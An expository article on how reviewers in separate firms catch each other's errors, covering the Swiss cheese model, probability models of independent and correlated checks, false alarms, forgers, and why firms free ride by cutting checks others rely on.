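# Human checkpoints across supply chains and what happens when firms remove them

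## What does it mean for firms to check each other's work?

A doctor's prescription usually goes to a pharmacy, a separate business with its own staff and budget. Suppose a patient should take one tablet a week, but the doctor writes one a day. The pharmacist notices that the dose is far above the usual one and rings the practice. The doctor corrects the prescription, and the patient gets the right dose without learning that anything was wrong. The doctor doesn't pay for this check or decide how many pharmacists are on shift to do it.

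Firms in many trades check each other's work. A bank may query a payment before sending it on, and an airline's mechanics may find a fault that a repair shop left behind. Each firm can save money by employing fewer checkers, and the effect on errors depends on how the firms' checks combine.

A checkpoint is a step at which a person examines work and can stop, query or correct it before it moves on. The person must be able to act, so a warehouse worker's check is not a checkpoint if the worker sees a wrong label but has nobody to tell. The chain is the series of firms that a product, payment or document passes through, here the practice and then the pharmacy. Detection probability is the chance that a checkpoint catches an error that reaches it. If a pharmacist would catch eight of every ten wrong doses, the detection probability for wrong doses is 0.8. An escaped error is one that gets past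 every checkpoint and reaches the end user, here the patient.

The chance of catching an error depends on the kind of error as well as on the checkpoint. A pharmacist who knows the normal range for a drug is likely to spot a tenfold overdose but can do little about a wrong diagnosis, because a prescription for the wrong illness may look correct. A checkpoint also can't catch errors made after it, so the doctor has no chance to notice if pharmacy staff pick the wrong box from the shelf. Even a checkpoint that works well has drawbacks, because the pharmacist's time is expensive and querying a correct prescription delays it.

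### Defense in depth

Engineers who build dangerous plants assume that any single safeguard may fail, so they use several barriers to keep one failure alone from causing harm. This approach is called defense in depth, a term that comes from the military. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the French and German armies of the First World War devised deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through the front line. The NRC's own use of the term has roots in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb.

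In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published a study of major accidents at large nuclear power plants. According to the study, as quoted in NRC (2016), even if a run of failures destroyed the reactor core, the public would face no hazard "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The US Department of Energy's *Defense in Depth*, a passage from one of its safety standards, is stricter. Designers may not rely completely on any one layer, however good it is, and must also protect the barriers themselves and plan further measures in case the barriers do not fully work. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, written for the NRC, that usage of the term "defense in depth" has varied over the years.

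Someone plans the barriers in a reactor. The largest difference from a prescription is that the plant's owner can count the barriers and pays for all of them.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, applied the engineers' idea to people and organizations. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace his first version to an evening he spent in a pub with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who then headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the image of Swiss cheese a few years later.

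*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, presents the famous version of the Swiss cheese model. Each slice of cheese represents a defense. Some defenses are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as anesthetists and pilots, and others are procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Normally, another slice stops whatever gets through a hole, but harm follows when the holes in many slices briefly line up and leave a clear path from the hazard to the victim. For a human checkpoint, the holes are the errors the person would miss at a particular moment, given conditions such as the shift and the queue at the counter. A detection probability is an average over many such moments.

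Reason gives two origins for the holes in the defenses. Active failures are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes and broken rules) by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. They affect the defenses directly, and usually briefly. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years. Reason adds that these decisions need not have been mistaken. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors, while others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave a lasting hole.

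The loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge involved both a mistake by the crew and problems that began elsewhere. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, describes an overworked and undermanned crew that left harbor with the bow doors open. Management had pressed them hard to meet the docking schedule at Dover, and a very high tide and unsuitable docking facilities had left the ship trimmed nose-down. In Reason's account, each of these factors was necessary for the disaster, but none was sufficient.

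Reason supported his argument with an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Reason judged at least 92% of these causes to be man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions higher up. These figures need some caution, because the number of latent causes an inquiry finds depends partly on how far back it looks. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason as conceding in 1997 that attention may have shifted too far toward causes remote from the accident.

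Cutting a reviewer's post closely fits the description of a latent condition. A manager makes the decision far from the patient, and nothing goes wrong that day. The gap stays open until an error arrives that the reviewer would have caught.

### What the model leaves out

Reason's diagram has no probabilities in it, so a reader cannot tell from it whether removing one slice of five makes an accident slightly more likely or ten times more likely. That depends on how the miss rates of the slices multiply. The diagram also does not show whether one slice affects another, for example whether a second reviewer reads less carefully because a first one has already signed. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze reproduce, Reason grants that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and says he never intended it as a scientific model at that level.

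Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher with a rival theory of accidents, criticized the model more harshly in 2011. She called it another version of the 1930s domino theory, in which an accident is a row of falling dominoes. She also pointed out that the model assumes the barriers are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely.

Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University defends Reason in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). He argues that in a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is enough to bring down the last, whereas when one of Reason's barriers fails, the next will normally hold, and any single working barrier would have prevented the accident. His argument is the stronger one here, but the criticism that the model assumes independent barriers is harder to dismiss. He half concedes it in a footnote, saying that real barriers are often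 not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He does not count this as a fault of the model. That seems fair enough for an investigator explaining a past accident, but it matters more for a manager deciding how many reviewers to keep, because another reviewer adds little if they would miss the same things as the others.

Hopkins's explanation of major accidents is also directly relevant to firms that cut reviewers. If barriers were independent and each seldom failed, they would almost never all fail together. Major accidents still happen, in his view because barriers that were supposed to be in place were missing, not because of bad luck.

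### When the slices belong to different firms

Reason's 1990 framework starts with decision makers, who set production and safety goals for the whole system and divide money, equipment, people and time between them. A doctor's practice and a pharmacy have no such decision maker in common. Each has its own managers and budget, so nobody can move money from the practice to the pharmacy, even if an extra hour of checking would do more good there. A regulator may set rules for both, but it runs neither. Whether the pharmacy's owner has enough reason to pay for catching a doctor's mistakes is a separate question.

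Information splits along the same lines. The doctor may know why an unusual dose is right for this patient, while the pharmacist may know that the patient also buys something that reacts badly with the drug. Neither necessarily knows how carefully the other is checking. If the pharmacy goes from two pharmacists to one on Saturdays, the doctors probably won't hear of it and will go on prescribing as before. Reason warned that even inside a single organization, elaborate defenses make a system opaque to the people who control it. When a system spans several firms, nobody may ever have seen all of it.

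Errors are harder to learn from when the checks are split between firms. Reason held that after an adverse event, it is much more useful to ask how and why the defenses failed than to ask who blundered. A pharmacy can investigate failures at its own counter, but it usually has no power to question the doctor's receptionist or read the practice's staffing records.

Nobody designed these checks as a system, either. The checks on a prescription accumulated as doctors, pharmacies and wholesalers each arranged their own work, whereas a reactor's barriers are on one set of plans. Sidney Dekker, another critic of the Swiss cheese model, objects to picturing even a single organization as separate, independent parts. In Larouzee and Le Coze's summary, he argues that people who picture a system this way will look after the quality of each part and fail to consider the whole. Among separate firms this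 is the ordinary division of labor, since each safety manager has authority over only one part. The firms can also drift. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reproduces a diagram after the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in which several actors shift more or less independently within the space of acceptable performance. Every firm can stay within its own rules while the number of people who look at a prescription falls from four to one.

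Separate ownership can make it easier to question someone else's work. A pharmacist does not report to the doctor, so they can query a dose without contradicting a boss.

### Formal and incidental checkpoints

Formal checkpoints are those that somebody deliberately set up, such as a pharmacist's review of each prescription, the inspection of goods on arrival and the second signature on a large payment. Each has a name, a person responsible for it and usually a cost that shows in the accounts. Somebody has to decide to remove one, and a colleague can object.

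People notice other errors while doing something else. A wholesaler's clerk typing in pharmacies' orders sees that a small shop has asked for a hundred boxes of a drug when it normally takes ten, and rings to ask. A pharmacy assistant handing over a bag at the counter remembers that the customer is collecting for a child. Checking isn't in either person's job description, but both are checkpoints as long as they can raise a query before the medicine moves on. They are incidental checkpoints because their checking is a by-product of other work.

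Reason describes an example of such checking from La Porte's research group at Berkeley, which studied air traffic control. When one controller had an unusually large number of aircraft on the screen, supervisors and other controllers would gather round silently and watch for danger points. If they found one, they pointed at it. When the load eased, they drifted away. These people were all in one room and worked for one organization that had staff to spare at that moment, whereas a clerk at a wholesaler checking another firm's work has only a telephone number and perhaps a few minutes.

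Incidental checks are easy to lose because they leave little trace. Reason, borrowing a phrase from earlier research, calls reliability "a dynamic non-event" because people keep making timely adjustments and the successful outcome rarely attracts attention. The wholesaler's managers may have no record of the odd orders their clerk has queried over the years. If they connect the pharmacies' computers directly to the warehouse to save the cost of typing, the decision is sensible given what they know. But they also lose the clerk's sense of what a normal order looks like, which nobody considered or even knew about. The same loss can occur with the clerk still at the desk, if the daily pile grows from forty orders to two hundred and leaves no time to wonder about any of them. A pharmacy that used to get a call about every strange order can't cite its contract when the calls stop, because no clause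 required them.

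## How much does reliability fall when several firms each remove a check?

When checks are independent, the chance that an error escapes all of them is the product of the separate chances of a miss. Let e be the share of items that start out with an error, and let d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ be the detection probabilities of n checkpoints. A checkpoint that catches a share d of the errors misses the other 1 − d, so the share of items that reach the end user with an error is

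escape rate = e × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

In an invented example, one item in 100 starts out with an error, and five firms check every item in turn. Each firm catches and corrects 80% of the errors that reach it. Out of a million items, 10,000 have an error. The first firm misses 2,000 of these, the second misses 400, the third 80, the fourth 16, and the fifth 3.2 on average.

If one firm stops checking, 16 errors per million escape instead of 3.2, whichever firm it is. If two firms stop, 80 escape, and if three stop, 400 do. With no checks, 10,000 escape. Each removal multiplies the escaped errors by five because each reviewer was letting one error in five past. In general, removing a check with detection probability d multiplies the escape rate by 1/(1 − d). The factor is 2 for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and 20 for one who catches 95%.

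Reducing the number of checks from five to two lowers the share of items that reach the end user without an error from 99.99968% to 99.96%, a fall of about 0.04 percentage points. But a hospital that treats the people harmed by those errors sees 125 times as many of them. The share of good items is a sensible measure for errors like mislabeled socks, but for overdoses it makes more sense to track the number of people harmed.

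Firms can also underestimate the combined effect of their cuts even when each calculates its own correctly. A firm that assumes the other four will keep checking calculates that removing its own check adds 12.8 escaped errors per million. If three firms do this, their estimates total 38.4, but the actual increase is 396.8, about ten times as much, because each firm counted on checks that the other two were about to remove.

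Reliability also falls when firms weaken their checks without removing them. Suppose all five firms keep their reviewers but give them less time, and detection at each firm falls from 80% to 60%. Each firm's miss rate doubles, so escaped errors rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, to about 102 per million.

### Checks compared with production steps

Multiplication works the other way in a well-known model of production. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A product in this model goes through n tasks, and a worker's quality q is the share of the product's full value that survives the worker's task, on average. Expected output is

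output = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps*, a blog post that applies the model to software delivery, leaves out capital and uses an example with ten tasks and B equal to 1. Output is 9.04 if every worker has a quality of 0.99, but falls to 5.99 at 0.95 and 3.49 at 0.90.

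Workers in Kremer's model can't make up for one another's mistakes. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one, and a car with badly fitted brakes is dangerous however well someone painted it. His formula multiplies the chances of success at each task, so every extra task is one more thing that can go wrong. With a series of checks, a single catch is enough, so the chances of a miss multiply instead and every extra check helps. The blog post's formula gives a lower output for each added stage, which is odd if the stage is a test. The post deals with this by assuming that the test improves the work that later stages receive.

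Most supply chains contain both tasks and checks, so the position of a check matters. In the example above, every error was present at the start. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 10,000 errors arise at each of the five firms, and that each firm's reviewer checks items on their way out. Only the first firm's errors pass through all five reviews. The last firm's errors go through one, and 400 of them escape. In total, about 500 errors per million escape, compared with 3.2 in the earlier example. Removing the first firm's reviewer raises that total by less than 3, while removing the last firm's reviewer raises it by about 2,000.

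In Kremer's version with sequential stages, an early check also saves the labor that later workers would have put into a spoiled item. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. A mistake near the end destroys more value, and Kremer shows that the most skilled workers therefore end up in the later stages. So a firm at the start of a supply chain that cuts its reviewers may mainly cause wasted work at later stages, while a cut at the end sends errors straight to the customer.

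### Easy and hard errors

The product formula assumes that checks are independent, which is doubtful because some errors are harder to see than others. A pharmacist, for example, can spot a tenfold overdose more easily than a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose the five firms still have an average detection rate of 80%, but 80% of the errors are easy and 20% are hard. Each firm catches 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The first firm again misses 2,000 errors out of 10,000, but 1,600 of those are hard, so the second firm catches only 700 of the 2,000, or 35%. Almost all the easy errors are gone by the third firm, whose reviewer catches about 21% of what is left.

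| Checks in place | Escaped errors per million, independent checks | Escaped errors per million, easy and hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 655 |
| 4 | 16 | 819 |
| 3 | 80 | 1,025 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With five checks, the chain lets through about 200 times as many errors as the product formula predicts. It would take 29 such checks to reach the 3.2 per million that the formula predicts for five.

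Each removal also has a smaller proportional effect. Going from five checks to four raises escaped errors by a quarter, whereas under the product formula they rise fivefold. But the cut adds more errors in absolute terms, 164 per million against 12.8 with independent checks, because far more errors were already escaping. A removal adds fewer errors than it would with independent checks only when few checks are left.

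The gap between the firms' separate estimates and the real outcome also shrinks. If three firms each expect to add 164 errors, their estimates total 492. The actual increase is 645, about 1.3 times that total, compared with ten times when the checks were independent. So the claim that separate cuts combine to do much more harm than anyone expected depends heavily on how independent the checks are.

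These figures also show how a firm could misjudge its own reviewers. The fifth firm's reviewer catches 80% of a fair sample of errors but only 20% of the errors that actually reach the firm, because the four earlier firms have already caught the easy ones. A firm that measures only the second rate could conclude that its reviewer is useless.

Even when all five reviewers do their usual work, a third of the hard errors get past them. Hard errors therefore offer another explanation for major accidents, which Hopkins attributed to missing barriers.

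### The Eckhardt and Lee model

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), works out the general case for computer programs. Engineers who want very reliable software sometimes ask several teams to write the same program separately, then run all the versions together and take the majority answer. They hope the versions will fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee define a function θ(x), the share of a population of programmers whose program would fail on input x. An input with a high θ is difficult, and many programs will fail on it together.

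Pick two programs at random and give them both the same random input. The chance that both fail is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be the first term alone. That is true only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails in one condition and a 0.6 chance in the other, and someone picks the condition at random. Each coin lands tails half of the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

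For checkpoints, θ is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular kind of error, and the chance that n reviewers all miss an error is the average of θⁿ across all errors. In the example with easy and hard errors, θ is 0.05 for the easy four-fifths and 0.8 for the hard fifth, so its average is 0.2 and its variance is 0.09. The chance that two reviewers both miss an error is the square of the average plus the variance, or 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, which gives the 1,300 in the table.

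Eckhardt and Lee's programmers work separately, but their programs still fail on some of the same inputs. Similarly, five firms with no contact, shared training or common software may all let the same faulty prescription through because it would look right to almost anyone. Careful reviewers aren't enough to prevent this, since the departure from independence depends on how much θ varies, not on how low it is.

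Inputs that are hard for every program can greatly reduce the benefit of adding versions, even when failures are very rare. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a few inputs that were harder than the rest. Going from one version to five cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee chose this distribution themselves and acknowledged the lack of data.

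In the 1980s, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of a program from the same requirements, then ran a million tests on each version. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence assumption did not hold for that program. The experiment shows that working separately is not enough to make errors independent. But it covered one problem and one set of programmers, so it is weak evidence of how strongly errors would correlate among pharmacists or bank clerks.

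Correlated checks are still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that the known experiments with diverse software found it more reliable on average than a single version. Checkpoints have a further advantage over Eckhardt and Lee's programs because one objection is enough to stop an item. Five reviewers deciding by majority vote would let through 94% of the hard errors in the example, compared with 33% when any one of them can stop the item.

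Difficulty can also vary with the day. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to components whose chance of failure varies with operating conditions. Suppose every reviewer in the chain misses 10% of errors on quiet days and 30% on busy days, half of all days are busy, and all five firms are busy on the same days. The average miss rate is still 20%, but 12 errors per million escape all five checks instead of 3.2. Firms that all cut staff before the same holiday rush would be in this position.

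A chain gains most from a reviewer who finds the others' hard cases easy. If a specialist who catches 90% of the hard errors but only half of the easy ones replaces the fifth reviewer, escaped errors fall from 655 per million to 82, even though the specialist's average catch rate is 58% and the departing reviewer's was 80%. A manager who ranks reviewers by their average would fire the most useful person in the chain. Training everyone on the same cases can cause a similar loss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

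### The beta-factor method

Estimating θ for every kind of error takes a lot of data. Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries often use a simpler approach, the beta-factor method, and the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes a procedure for estimating the number it needs. The method splits a component's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable all the components at once, such as a common power supply, and the rest are independent. If one reviewer misses an error with probability m, then for n reviewers

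chance that all miss ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

The term βm covers common-cause misses, in which several checks miss an error for the same reason. For example, if every pharmacist in the chain consults a reference book that lists the wrong maximum dose, they could all miss the same dosing error. Several firms could also miss the same errors if they buy software from the same supplier or use the same AI model to read documents.

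Even when β is small, shared causes soon account for most escaped errors as checks are added. In the five-firm example, where m is 0.2, a β of 0.1 means that about 202 errors per million escape all five checks. Of these, 200 come from the shared cause, and adding more checks of the same kind would not stop them. Removing one of the five checks raises the total by only about 4%, but leaving only two raises it to about 524. A firm that wants fewer escaped errors should therefore spend its money on the reference book.

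The method's weakness is that it uses a single number, β, to describe all the dependence between checks. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe failures whose probability varies from input to input, and the example of easy and hard errors supports their doubt. A β of about 0.62 reproduces the 1,300 errors that escape two checks, but with the same β the formula predicts about 1,240 for five checks, nearly twice the correct figure of 655. An estimate of β from pairs of reviewers is therefore a poor guide to a longer chain. The formula does better where a shared cause defeats either every check or none, as with the wrong entry in the reference book.

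### False alarms and delay

In these models, more checks always reduce escaped errors, provided that reviewers do not relax because others also check. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, mentions a theorem by Moore and Shannon that a system of unreliable components can be completely reliable if it has enough of them. Sah points out that this would require an infinite number of components, at an infinite cost.

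Reviewers also stop good items. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways to arrange a pair of people who screen projects. In series, both must approve a project. If each approves with probability p, it gets through with probability p². In parallel, a project that one screener rejects can go to the other, so it gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Screening in series lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones.

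Checks that seem to be in series are sometimes in parallel. A patient with a wrong prescription may take it to another pharmacy if the first one refuses to fill it. If each pharmacy catches 80% of wrong prescriptions, 36% of them get filled at one of the two. The only pharmacy in an area would fill 20%, and two checks in series would let through 4%.

Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends screening in series to n levels and includes the cost of each evaluation. A project that each level approves with probability p passes all n levels with probability pⁿ and goes through (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) evaluations on average. Suppose each reviewer in the five-firm example wrongly stops one good item in 100. If every stop is final, a bad item goes through 1.25 evaluations on average and a good item goes through 4.9, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on good items.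 Together, the five firms stop about 48,500 good items per million. The fifth firm stops about 9,500 of these while catching 12.8 bad items, which is about 740 false alarms for each error caught. If some errors are easy to catch and others are hard, the fifth firm catches 164 bad items, and the ratio falls to 58 false alarms per error.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, rejection is final, but when a pharmacist queries a prescription, a phone call usually resolves the query and the patient gets the medicine. The delay is minor for a repeat prescription but could be serious for an urgent one. Sah and Stiglitz observe that if the cost of delay grows with the number of evaluations, screening in series has the highest delay cost of the arrangements they compare.

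They also derive the best number of levels. If reviewers approve good items with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, it is

best n = ln(R × ln p₂ / ln p₁) / ln(p₁ / p₂)

R is the expected loss from passing bad items divided by the expected gain from passing good ones, adjusted for the cost of evaluations. Suppose a good item earns $10, an escaped error does $1,000 of harm and each evaluation costs five cents. With the approval rates above, the best number of checks is three. If an escaped error does $10,000 of harm, the best number is four. Ten times the harm justifies only one more check because each added check removes most of the remaining errors.

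Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of levels falls when incoming projects improve or evaluations become more expensive. A firm can therefore have good reason to remove a check, for instance if its suppliers now make fewer mistakes. But the formula treats misses as independent, and it describes one organization that pays for every evaluation and bears the whole loss, which no firm does in a chain of separate firms.

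### An adversary who looks for the gap

The average detection rate hardly matters when someone is trying to deceive the reviewers. A doctor who writes the wrong dose isn't trying to get it past the pharmacist, but someone who forges an invoice will choose the kind of forgery that reviewers find hardest to spot.

In the five-firm example, where some errors are easy to catch and some are hard, an accidental error has a 6.6% chance of passing all five checks. The product formula would put that chance at 0.03%. A forger who knows which errors are hard to catch can send only those, and succeeds 33% of the time. Over five attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 86%. If three of the firms drop their checks, a single attempt succeeds 64% of the time. The full chain was already too weak to stop a patient forger, so removing checks mainly reduces the number of attempts the forger needs.

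Adding identical checks helps slowly against a forger if each reviewer has some chance of catching the forgery, and adding a different kind of check helps much faster. The specialist who catches 90% of hard errors would cut the forger's chance of success from 33% to about 4%. If some forgery is certain to get past every reviewer, a hundred identical checks are no better than one. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) notes a common view that redundancy without diversity is useless against a systematic attack, which is strictly true only in this case. The paper itself argues that probability models apply to security as well as to accidents, and it discusses what independence between layers of defense means when someone is attacking them.

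Extra checks can also increase the effort an attack requires. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini include the attacker's effort in their model for this reason in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. Each failed attempt takes the forger time and gives the defenders a chance to notice a pattern. Separate firms can easily miss that pattern. If the first four attempts fail at four different firms, each firm has seen only one bad invoice, and unless the firms tell each other, they won't see a pattern when the fifth arrives.

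## Why would a firm remove a check that other firms rely on?

A firm that employs a reviewer pays the whole wage, but the errors the reviewer catches would have cost several firms money. If a wrong dose reaches a patient, the pharmacy may owe compensation, the doctor may lose patients and the wholesaler may lose the pharmacy's business. A manager who counts only their own firm's share of these losses will value the check less than all the firms together would.

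### Payoffs in the five-firm example

In the five-firm example with independent checks, suppose each escaped error costs $100,000, split equally among the firms, and each check costs $5 per item. With no checks, one item in 100 reaches the end user with an error, so the expected loss is $1,000 per item. One check catches 80% of the errors and cuts the expected loss to $200. It therefore saves the five firms $800 per item in expected losses, of which $160 goes to the firm that pays for the check. A second check has only a fifth as many errors left to catch, so it saves a fifth as much.

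| Checks in place | Escaped errors per million | Value of the last check to all five firms, per item | Value of the last check to the firm that pays, per item | Cost of checks and errors together, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | – | – | $1,000.00 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $800.00 | $160.00 | $205.00 |
| 2 | 400 | $160.00 | $32.00 | $50.00 |
| 3 | 80 | $32.00 | $6.40 | $23.00 |
| 4 | 16 | $6.40 | $1.28 | $21.60 |
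| 5 | 3.2 | $1.28 | $0.26 | $25.32 |

A single owner of all five firms would keep four checks, because the fourth saves $6.40 per item and costs $5, while the fifth would save only $1.28. Separate firms keep three, because the fourth check saves the firm paying for it just $1.28. Once three checks remain, no firm can gain by changing only its own decision, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. With three checks, 80 errors per million escape, five times as many as with four.

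The mistake of keeping three checks instead of four costs the firms only $1.40 per item, and keeping all five would cost them more than keeping three. The damage is greater if some of the harm falls on people outside the chain. If patients bear half of the $100,000, each firm's share drops from $20,000 to $10,000, the firms keep only two checks, and 400 errors per million escape.

The firms also keep three checks in the version of the example where some errors are easy to catch and others are hard, so the checks tend to miss the same ones. A single owner would keep all five, because the fourth and fifth are worth about $21 and $16 to the group. Stopping at three lets through 1,025 errors per million instead of 655. That is only about 1.6 times as many, far below a fivefold increase, but it costs the firms about $27 per item, compared with $1.40 when the checks are independent.

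With independent checks, any three of the five firms could be the ones that check, and each would rather be one of the two that don't. A firm that checks pays $6.60 per item, including its share of the remaining losses, compared with $1.60 for a firm that doesn't check. The firms may also have no way to agree on which of them will check. If none of them can see the others' staffing and each checks an item with some fixed probability, the equilibrium probability is about 72%. Sometimes all five firms check and sometimes hardly any do, and on average 131 errors per million escape.

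### When every firm expects the others to stay

The outcome can be much worse if the firms are wrong about each other. Suppose all five checks are in place and each manager assumes the other four will remain. Dropping a check then saves the firm $5 per item and seems to cost it $0.26. But if all five firms drop their checks, the expected loss rises to $1,000 per item. Each firm goes from paying about $5.06 per item for its reviewer and its share of the losses to paying $200.

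This collapse would last only until a firm noticed it and had time to hire, because the firm could bring back its reviewer for $5 and save itself $160. Own-share accounting alone leads firms to remove one layer too many. All five disappear only if the firms are mistaken about one another or make their cuts at the same time, before any of them can react. Simultaneous cuts might happen in a recession, or when a vendor offers all the firms the same labor-saving software in the same year.

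Even the single owner would drop one of the five checks, so the first removal is not a mistake. The outcome then depends on whether the remaining firms know about it when they decide what to do with their own checks.

### Total effort, weakest links and best shots

Real firms can keep or drop a reviewer, but they can also decide how much time the reviewer spends on each item. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzes how much effort separate parties put into a shared system and distinguishes three ways their efforts can combine, which he illustrates with city walls. In the total effort case, a single wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, attackers can get in wherever the wall is lowest. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

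Independent checks are a case of total effort, though the product formula hides this. Write a firm's detection probability as

d = 1 − exp(−x)

where x is the firm's effort and exp is the exponential function. The chance of a miss is then exp(−x), and multiplying such terms adds their exponents, so

escape rate = share of items with an error × exp(−(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ))

Only the total effort matters. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors supplies about 1.6 units of effort, and one who catches 96% supplies twice as much.

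In Varian's model, firm i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. It adds effort until

vᵢ × P′(x₁ + x₂) = cᵢ

where P′ is the increase in reliability from a little more total effort. Each firm therefore has a total that it would like to see. It makes up the difference if the other firm does less than that, and does nothing if the other firm already does more. The firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost has the highest target, so it does all the work and the other free rides.

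A firm stops adding effort when its own share of the loss times the escape rate equals the cost of one more unit of effort, whereas a single owner would count the whole loss. If n firms share the loss equally, n times as many errors escape as would under a single owner, which is the fivefold gap in the example.

The wrong firm can also end up doing the checking. Suppose a wholesaler could review an order for $2 but bears only 5% of the loss, while a hospital would need $5 and bears half of it. The hospital gains more per dollar spent on checking, so it reviews the order, even though the wholesaler could have done so for less than half the price.

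Varian finds that adding identical parties to a total-effort system leaves their combined effort unchanged, although the best level of effort rises because each new party brings its own stake. A chain that splits a fixed loss among more firms does worse, because each firm's share shrinks. If ten firms split the $100,000 loss, a third check is worth only $3.20 to the firm that would pay for it, so only two checks remain and 400 errors per million get through.

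Varian finds that reliability does not improve either, and may fall, when one party decides first and the other can see what it did, rather than both deciding at the same time. The firm with the most at stake may announce that it will do nothing, leaving the job to a firm with a lower target. In the five-firm example, three checks still remain if the firms decide one after another, but the first two to decide can drop theirs and leave the cost to the last three.

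Weakest-link problems arise in a chain when no firm can repair another's lapse. If a vaccine spoils in a warm truck, for example, a careful clinic can't make it safe to use. Nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful firm, so in Varian's model the firm with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. Varian credits Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work with showing that such a system has many equilibria, in which all firms contribute the same amount, anywhere from zero to some maximum. If identical firms settle at that maximum, they contribute exactly as much as they should, however many of them there are.

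When the cost of checking varies between parties, adding parties makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can check cheaply. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone for whom checking is expensive.

Hirshleifer's best-shot case describes checks that overlap completely. If the other reviewers would miss every error that the best reviewer misses, their work adds nothing. According to Varian, Hirshleifer found that it is generally efficient for only the contributors with the lowest costs to do any work. Firms whose reviewers all rely on the same reference book are partly in this position, and some of them may be right to stop checking.

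### Interdependent security

Independent checks are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm checks, other firms gain less from checking. In the five-firm example, if one of the three remaining checkers quits, a firm that isn't checking gains by taking its place. When checks are strategic complements, a firm gains more from checking if others check too, so one firm's withdrawal can lead the others to withdraw.

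*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives an example of complements in which two airlines exchange passengers' bags. Each can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but neither screens the bags the other hands over. In the example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 20% chance of passing one to its partner. A destroyed plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 95.

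Screening costs an airline 95. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 100, so it is worth the cost. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 80, because a fifth of the time a bomb from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline therefore does best by matching the other, although each pays 95 if both screen and has an expected loss of 280 if neither does. Both outcomes are equilibria whenever screening costs between 80 and 100. With a very large number of airlines, Kunreuther and Heal's formula raises the lower limit only to about 82.

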